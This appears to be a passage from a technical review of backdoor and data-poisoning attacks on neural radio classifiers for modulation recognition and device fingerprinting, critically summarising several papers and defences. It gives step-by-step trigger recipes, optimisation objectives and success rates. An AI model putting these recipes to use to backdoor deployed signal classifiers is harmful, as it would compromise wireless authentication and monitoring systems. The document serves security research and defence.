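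The second method uses t-SNE to reduce the activity to two or three dimensions, then trains a support vector machine to separate clean signals from poisoned ones. With 80 poisoned signals and suitable settings, it was more than 98% accurate. However, the support vector machine needs training examples already labeled as clean or poisoned. A defender who had those labels for the suspect dataset could delete the poisoned signals without using this method.

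The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many clean signals were in the test. If 80 of 800 signals were poisoned, labeling all 800 as clean would be 90% accurate. The experiment does show that the poisoned signals occupy a different region of the hidden layer, but a defender would still need a way to find that region without labels.

Older statistical methods may be enough to defend against a simple rotation. For a signal with an average power of 1, the average of (*I*² + *Q*²)² over the symbols is 1 for 8PSK and 1.32 for QAM16. Rotation doesn't change either value, so a rotated QAM16 signal labelled "8PSK" would have the wrong average for its label. Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, argue that such statistics are particularly effective at exposing the attack. The main difficulty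 is that 8 to 16 symbols give only a rough estimate of the average, especially in strong noise.

### A trigger that never appears in the training data

Huang, Liu and Wang designed an attack to pass such checks. Its poisoned signals have true labels, and none of them contains the trigger. In their example, the attacker wants the classifier to mistake 8PSK for BPSK:

1. Generate a trigger *t*, a short burst of random values at a random position in the 128 samples.
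2. Add it to an 8PSK signal and record the resulting features, meaning the vector that an existing network calculates before it chooses a label.
3. Take a real BPSK signal and find a tiny change *p* that gives it nearly the same features.
4. Put the changed BPSK signal into the training set with its correct label, "BPSK".
5. When somebody transmits an 8PSK signal, transmit *t* at the same time, so that the receiver gets the sum of the two.

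If *f* is the function that calculates the features, step 3 minimises

‖*f*(*x*<sub>8PSK</sub> + *t*) − *f*(*x*<sub>BPSK</sub> + *p*)‖²

while keeping each entry of *p* between −0.0001 and 0.0001, a small fraction of a typical sample's amplitude. The poisoned signal still looks like BPSK on a constellation diagram. During training, the network learns to answer "BPSK" for features that really belong to 8PSK with the trigger.

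The experiment used 250 signals from each class at each noise level. The attacker had altered 100 of the BPSK signals, which was 40% of the target class and 20% of all the training signals. With a trigger 40 samples long, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time at every noise level. The classifier rarely misclassified ordinary signals above −5 dB.

This attacker doesn't need to control the transmitter that sends the data, since a second transmitter can supply the trigger. But Huang, Liu and Wang assume that the channel leaves the trigger unchanged, whereas in practice the burst and the 8PSK signal would travel along different paths and arrive with different phases and strengths. They also don't report how often a clean classifier misread 8PSK signals with the same burst, which covers almost a third of each signal and could cause errors without a backdoor. The attacker also needs a network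 whose features resemble those of the victim's network.

The defence was activation clustering, with two groups for each label. At 18 dB, the 8PSK signals formed one cluster, but the BPSK signals formed two, one clean and one poisoned. Detection was reliable for triggers longer than about 25 samples, the same ones that worked well for the attacker.

Unlike the support vector machine, this method needs no examples marked as poisoned. It does need a rule for deciding when a split is meaningful, because an algorithm set to make two groups will always make two. The high poisoning rate probably helped the defender, since clusters of 150 and 100 signals are easy to see and a cluster of five might not be.

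Attackers who control training can achieve similar success rates by optimising the trigger for the task. *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification* reports success rates above 99.2% for a method designed for use by a dishonest outside trainer. The method works with false or true labels and also applies to device identification.

### Placing the trigger with an explanation method

Explanation methods show which parts of an input influenced a model's answer. Engineers use them to check a model, but an attacker can use them to find its weak points. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, used one called SHAP to decide where in a signal to put the trigger:

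1. Divide the 640 samples of each signal into 10 or 20 windows. Rotate each window so that its average phase is zero.
2. Replace a random selection of windows with windows from other signals. Measure how much the model's score for the target label changes when one particular window is put back.
3. Repeat this 100 times for each window and average the results over many signals. Choose the window that raises the score most.
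4. Collect the same window from signals that really belong to the target class. Calculate their median *μ* and their first principal component *u*, the direction in which they vary most.
5. Combine the two into a trigger, undo the rotation from step 1, and add the trigger to the signal before transmission.

The trigger is

*t* = α · (λ*μ* + (1 − λ)*u*) / ‖λ*μ* + (1 − λ)*u*‖

where λ sets the mix and α sets the strength, which was 15 to 24 decibels below the average level of the window. The attacker poisons some training signals in this way, changes their labels to the target, and later adds the trigger to new signals.

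The rotation in step 1 deals with the main weakness of a fixed phase shift by defining the trigger relative to the phase of its own window. If a channel rotates the whole signal, the trigger rotates with it. The simulation included a random phase over the full circle and a fading channel, in which echoes strengthen or weaken the signal.

Against a convolutional network, Salmi and Bogucka compared their attack with one that adds weak noise at random places and one that adds two fixed random patterns, one to *I* and one to *Q*:

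| Signal-to-noise ratio | Random places | Fixed patterns | Explanation-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The explanation method makes the attack much more successful in strong noise, but in weak noise the fixed patterns work about as well. The guided attack had similar success rates on a recurrent network and a fully connected one, and all three networks kept their accuracy on clean signals. The guided attack's best success rate was about 80%, well below the near-perfect rates for the hidden backdoor, though the hidden backdoor was tested with only two classes and an easier channel.

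Salmi and Bogucka report a "poisoning ratio" of about 4%, by which they mean the share of each signal that the attacker changes. They calculate it as 20 samples out of 512, although their windows are 32 or 64 samples long. They don't give the usual poisoning rate, which is the share of training signals that are poisoned, so we can't tell how much of the training data an attacker would need to control.

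The paper also describes an attacker who has access to the training data but not the model. But step 2 requires a model's scores, and the victim's model doesn't exist yet when the attacker poisons the data. The attacker would presumably have to train a substitute first and hope that both models are sensitive to the same window.

Three defences from image research had the following results:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse: anomaly score (suspicious above 2) | STRIP: entropy gap and confidence of detection | Activation clustering: detection rate |
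|---|---|---|---|
| Random places | 1.1 | about 0.05, 60% | 29.3% |
| Fixed patterns | 2.6 | about 0.8, 95% | 72.2% |
| Explanation-guided | 0.92 to 1.13 | about 0.02, 54% | 8.15% |

The fixed-pattern attack is the most similar to adding a coloured square to a photograph, and it is the only one that all three defences detected reasonably well.

The results for the guided attack need confirmation because Salmi and Bogucka reported the same range of Neural Cleanse scores, the same entropy gap of 0.02 and the same 54% for their attack with amplifier distortion, which uses a very different trigger. All of these figures are very unlikely to match by chance, so one set may have been copied from the other by mistake. The activation-clustering result is not duplicated, and it suggests that a defence that worked well against the hidden backdoor could miss a trigger modelled on real signals from the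 target class.

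## Can a radio trigger pass through real hardware, and can it fool device identification?

Most of the radio attacks described so far change I/Q samples in a stored dataset. A transmitted signal has to get through an amplifier, an antenna, the air and a receiver before it becomes part of such a dataset. If *s* = *I* + *jQ* stands for one I/Q sample, written as a single complex number, the receiver records approximately

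*x*[*n*] = e<sup>*jθ*</sup> Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *h*[*l*] · *P*(*s*[*n* − *l*]) + *w*[*n*]

Here *P* is the effect of the amplifier, *h*[*l*] is the strength and phase of an echo that arrives *l* samples late, θ is a phase offset and *w* is noise.

Amplifiers, echoes and phase offsets can each erase a trigger or imitate one. An amplifier flattens strong peaks, so it removes a trigger made of a few unusually strong samples. Echoes spread a short burst over neighbouring samples. A phase offset can cancel a trigger that rotates the signal's phase by a fixed angle, or produce the same rotation by accident. Many receivers also rescale the signal to a standard level, which removes any trigger that consists only of a change in strength.

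### Using the amplifier's distortion

An amplifier can raise a signal only up to a limit, beyond which it saturates. Engineers still run amplifiers close to that limit because they waste less power there. Saturation is especially a problem for signals that spread data over many carriers, as Wi-Fi does, because the carriers sometimes add up to a high peak.

Salmi and Bogucka based their amplifier attack on this distortion. They simulated an amplifier that leaves a sample alone if its amplitude is below a limit *A* and otherwise reduces the amplitude to *A* without changing the phase. The signals came in blocks of 160 samples, and the attack works as follows:

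1. Choose some of the training blocks before transmission. Find the samples whose amplitude is less than 10% below *A* and raise them to just above *A*.
2. Let the amplifier clip the blocks and the channel carry them to the receiver. Change the labels of the altered samples to the target scheme.
3. Train a separate network to imitate the amplifier, using pairs of inputs and outputs. Use it to estimate how the amplifier's output for an altered block differs from its output for the original.
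4. To activate the backdoor, transmit this estimated difference at the same time as somebody else's signal.

The trigger is hard to notice because ordinary blocks contain clipped samples too. In a signal with many carriers and average power *p*, the share of samples with an amplitude above *r* is about e<sup>−*r*²/*p*</sup>. The simulated limit *A* was 3 dB above the average level, so *A*² is about 2*p*. Roughly 22 of a block's 160 samples are therefore clipped without the attack, and the attacker clips about ten more.

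With 5% of the training blocks poisoned, the attack success rate was about 95% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB and above 92% from −8 to 10 dB. Clean accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the unpoisoned network's. An older attack with two fixed random patterns needed 15% of the blocks poisoned to reach a 95% success rate.

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both missed the backdoor. Activation clustering produced a separation score of 0.07, while a clear split should exceed 0.4. But Salmi and Bogucka clustered clean and triggered test signals, whereas the method normally clusters training samples that share a label.

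The evaluation was entirely simulated, and the simulated amplifier contributes little to the trigger. If the attacker raises a sample from 0.95*A* to just above *A*, the amplifier reduces it to *A*, so nearly all of the change comes from the attacker. A real amplifier saturates gradually and may also distort neighbouring samples, so its trigger could look quite different.

Step 4 is also simpler in the simulation than it would be over the air. Salmi and Bogucka add the estimated trigger directly to the test signal, arguing that fading does not affect triggers. They cite the phase-rotation attack as support, but the trigger in that attack is part of the signal, while theirs comes from a second transmitter and takes a different path. The hidden backdoor of Huang, Liu and Wang has the same difficulty.

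They present the physical attack as more practical because a well-protected dataset is hard to reach. However, the attacker still has to change labels, which are normally stored in that dataset. The attack would make more sense against a company that collects signals from outside transmitters and trusts the modulation they report.

In their later, explanation-guided attack, Salmi and Bogucka simulated a more realistic chain. Both in training and in testing, the trigger passed through an amplifier that saturates gradually, a channel with three paths, and a receiver that tries to undo the clipping. A standard formula for such an amplifier, with the smoothness setting they used, is

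|*P*(*s*)| = |*s*| / (1 + (|*s*|/*A*)⁴)<sup>1/4</sup>

so a sample with amplitude *A* comes out at 0.84*A*. The more realistic chain may help explain why this attack's best success rate was lower, at about 80%, although its trigger is also different.

### Identifying a transmitter by its flaws

Radio-frequency fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by the small hardware imperfections visible in its signal. No two sets of analog components are exactly alike, even in devices of the same model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the Threat* that such a fingerprint is harder to fake than a network address, which software can change. Neural networks for this task usually learn from the preamble, the standard opening of each transmission, so that they learn to recognise the device rather than the message.

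Fingerprinting is harder to backdoor than modulation classification. The difference between a modulation with two constellation points and one with four is large enough that a faint trigger leaves it intact. A fingerprint is a tiny distortion, so a strong trigger could mask it and make even a clean network misidentify the device. A weak trigger has to be distinguishable from the transmitter's own imperfections and from channel effects, which change whenever the transmitter moves.

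### Finding the part of the signal that matters

In 2024, Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*, assumed an attacker who can change 10% of the training signals but knows nothing about the network. They used LIME, an explanation method, to choose the trigger's position:

1. Train a small substitute network on the signals that the attacker can change.
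2. Divide each 256-sample signal from the target device into eight blocks. Set random blocks to zero and record how the substitute's answer changes.
3. Fit a simple linear model to these answers. Average its weights over many signals and choose the block with the highest weight.
4. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then reconstructs it. Average the compressed versions of the target device's signals and use the result as the trigger's values.
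5. Add the trigger to the chosen block and change the label to the target device.

The linear model *g* minimises Σ π<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *g*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>))², where *f* is the substitute network and π<sub>*i*</sub> gives more weight to altered signals *x*<sub>*i*</sub> that resemble the original. The method assumes that a device's fingerprint appears in the same part of the signal regardless of which network is used to detect it.

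The researchers used three public collections of recorded Wi-Fi signals and their own recordings of ten LoRa devices (LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio protocol). The results for a convolutional network on Wi-Fi were:

| Dataset | Devices | Clean accuracy without and with the backdoor | Attack success rate | After pruning and normal retraining | After pruning and faster retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
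| ORACLE | 16 | 93.9% → 87.6% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 63.8% |
| WiSig | 130 | 96.7% → 94.7% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 70.7% |
| CORES | 58 | 99.5% → 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 47.1% |

The loss of six percentage points on ORACLE might make a user suspicious. On the other two datasets, the backdoor did little or no damage.

The position of the trigger seems to matter more than its exact values. On a recurrent network, a trigger that imitated channel noise succeeded 16% of the time on ORACLE and 29% on CORES. Noise placed in the block chosen by LIME, an explanation method, succeeded 98% and 99% of the time, about as often as the autoencoder's trigger. But large values in the first eight samples also worked at least 97% of the time, and placing them there required no explanation method. The main advantage of the autoencoder's trigger is that it is smaller. An outlier detector flagged 1.0% of WiSig signals with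 this trigger and 2.3% of those with large values at the start.

Zhao and colleagues gave the defender clean, labelled data equal to 30% of the training set. Removing half of the neurons had little effect on most of the backdoors. Retraining the pruned network helped only when they used five times the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They do not tabulate clean accuracy after this treatment, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost. Converting the I/Q samples to spectrograms, which some networks take as input instead, weakened every trigger they tried on LoRa.

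### A backdoor that needs none of the victim's data

Labelled recordings of devices are scarce, so developers have started to use pre-trained models. These models learn from unlabelled signals how to turn a signal into a vector, called an output representation. A user downloads the model, records a few signals from their own devices, and trains a small classifier on the resulting vectors.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, describe an attacker who downloads a clean model, plants a backdoor and republishes it as an improved version. The attacker has no control over the user's data, labels or classifier training. The attack is "data-free" only in the sense that it needs none of the user's data, because the attacker still needs some unlabelled signals from other devices. The experiments used a fifth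 as many signals as the original training.

The attacker prepares eight triggers *t*<sub>*j*</sub>, each a burst of random noise 48 samples long, and eight fixed vectors *e*<sub>*j*</sub>. Retraining then minimises

*L* = Σ ‖*f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖² + Σ ‖*f*′(*x* + *t*<sub>*j*</sub>) − *e*<sub>*j*</sub>‖²

where *f* is the clean model and *f*′ the backdoored one. The first sum runs over clean signals and keeps their vectors as they were. The second runs over the 10% of signals that contain a trigger and moves their vectors to *e*<sub>*j*</sub>, whatever device sent them.

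A classifier that receives *e*<sub>*j*</sub> always gives the same answer, because nothing about the original device is left in the vector. The attacker doesn't know in advance which answer that will be. Suppose the classifier gives each device the score *W*<sub>*i*</sub> · *e* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *W*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> come from the user's training. If *e* is zero, only *b*<sub>*i*</sub> remains, and the classifier names the device with the highest *b*<sub>*i*</sub>.

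To reach several different devices, the attacker spreads the vectors out. One is zero, one has the same value in every position, and the rest are cosine waves

*e*<sub>*j*</sub> = ±(1 + (*j* − 1)/8) · *a* · cos(2π*jt*)

where *t* runs along the vector and *a* sets the size. Cosines with different whole numbers of cycles are at right angles to each other, so the vectors point in clearly different directions. Yun and colleagues similarly tied a siren to a vector of ones in their speech model, but one vector can produce only one wrong answer for each classifier.

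The next table covers nine pre-trained models, five that take I/Q samples and four that take spectrograms. The fourth column shows the error rate of a classifier that always names the same device, assuming all devices are equally common.

| Dataset | Devices | Wrong answers with a trigger | Wrong answers if it always named one device | Different devices reached with eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
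| ORACLE (Wi-Fi) | 16 | 90.8–93.8% | 93.8% | 2–8 |
| WiSig (Wi-Fi) | 130 | 89.7–98.8% | 99.2% | 5–8 |
| CORES (Wi-Fi) | 58 | 87.3–97.3% | 98.3% | 3–8 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 72.8–89.5% | 90.0% | 3–7 |
| The researchers' own (LoRa) | 10 | 89.4–90.8% | 90.0% | 3–5 |

Most of the results are close to the limit in the fourth column, as expected if each trigger forces a fixed answer. The triggers had less than 1% of the signal's power and lowered the accuracy of clean models by only 0.02 to 5.75 percentage points, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect. Clean accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, although the largest drop, on ORACLE, was more than five points.

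Zhao and colleagues call their attack "protocol-agnostic" because it works on both Wi-Fi and LoRa, and neither its triggers nor its vectors depend on the protocol. They do not report separate results for backdoors planted with Wi-Fi signals and activated with LoRa ones, so the paper provides weaker evidence on whether a single backdoor survives a change of protocol.

### Trying to clean the pre-trained model

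Fine-tuning on clean signals from the user's own devices hardly weakened the backdoors. When Zhao and colleagues updated 60% of the weights, one model that takes I/Q samples made slightly fewer mistakes on signals with a trigger, but most of the backdoors remained effective. They suggest that dormant neurons are the reason, the same idea that motivated fine-pruning for image models. They did not try fine-pruning on these models because it can reduce accuracy.

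The 2026 paper tested a stronger defence, knowledge distillation. The defender copies the suspect model, fine-tunes the copy on clean signals, and then trains the suspect model to imitate the copy. The share of wrong answers with a trigger fell to between 11% and 89% on CORES and between 21% and 74% on WiSig, but was still 74% to 90% on NetSTAR. Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes, since two of the distilled models recognised only about half of the clean signals from ORACLE or NetSTAR. Clean accuracy fell in about a third of all cases.

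STRIP did no better, because the entropies of the backdoored and clean models were almost the same. An outlier detector flagged about 6 percentage points more signals on ORACLE once they contained a trigger, but fewer on WiSig and NetSTAR.

Larger models could hold more backdoors. With many triggers, a model with 0.6 million parameters began to lose some of its backdoors, while one with 2.3 million kept them. Both models are tiny by current standards, so model size is unlikely to limit an attacker.

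### Can one trigger work for two radio tasks?

Salmi and Bogucka describe one earlier attack as transferable between modulation classification and fingerprinting. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack and applied it to both tasks. *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues) later extended it to poisoned samples with true labels.

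The method carries over from one task to the other, but the trigger doesn't. A dishonest training provider starts with random noise that has the same spread as the genuine signals and adds it to at most 10% of the samples in each poisoned signal. Training then adjusts the network and the trigger together by minimising

*L* = *L*<sub>clean</sub> + α*L*<sub>trigger</sub> + β*L*<sub>size</sub>

The last term keeps the trigger small. The attacker repeats this for each task, with different values of α and β.

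A trigger made for one of these datasets could hardly be reused unchanged on the other, because the modulation signals had 1,024 samples with values between −3 and 3, while the fingerprinting signals had 128 samples with values between −0.08 and 0.08. With at most 10% of the training signals poisoned and falsely labelled, separate triggers succeeded 100% of the time against modulation classification and 99.3% to 99.6% of the time against identification of 16 devices. The conditions were easy, since the modulation signals had a thousand times the power of the noise and the 16 transmitters were about 60 centimetres from the receiver.

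The version with true labels did equally well, but "clean-label" means less here than it did for chip layouts because the provider also changes the training objective to reward the network for misclassifying poisoned signals. An attacker who could only contribute correctly labelled data could not make that change.

### What a transmission would add

None of these studies sent a trigger through the air, whereas several audio researchers played theirs through loudspeakers.

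| Attack | Signals | Where the trigger was added |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier distortion (Salmi and Bogucka) | Simulated | Before the amplifier in training; directly to the signal in testing |
| Explanation-guided, modulation (Salmi and Bogucka) | Simulated | Before the amplifier and channel |
| Explanation-guided, fingerprinting (Zhao and colleagues) | Recorded | In software, after reception |
| Pre-trained models (Zhao and colleagues) | Recorded | In software, after reception |
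| Jointly trained trigger (Tang and colleagues) | Recorded | In software, after reception |

Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker has installed malware on the receiver, which adds the trigger to incoming samples. The trigger therefore doesn't have to pass through the radio channel, but malware with that much access might be able to change the classifier's output directly.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to a realistic setting by recording five LoRa devices at three positions in an office. The attack on pre-trained models worked at all three positions, but less well at the one closest to the receiver. They suggest that a trigger has less influence on a cleaner signal. The recordings test whether the backdoor still works when the genuine signal passes through different channels, but not whether the trigger itself would survive passing through a channel.

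The noise triggers could be particularly sensitive to phase. Half of them are the negatives of the other half, and multiplying a complex signal by −1 rotates it by 180°. A channel that added a 180° rotation would therefore turn one trigger into its negative, which leads to a different vector and possibly a different device. Other angles would produce bursts that were not in the model's training data. An attacker could probably reduce this problem by randomly rotating the triggers while planting the backdoor, but then a trigger and its negative could no longer lead to different answers.

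An impostor controls the transmitter and can build the trigger into the signal, while an attacker disrupting someone else's signal has to time the trigger separately. But the impostor's amplifier then adds its own fingerprint, which was not in the classifier's training data. These experiments add triggers only to signals from devices the classifier was trained to identify, and they give it no option to reject an unknown device.
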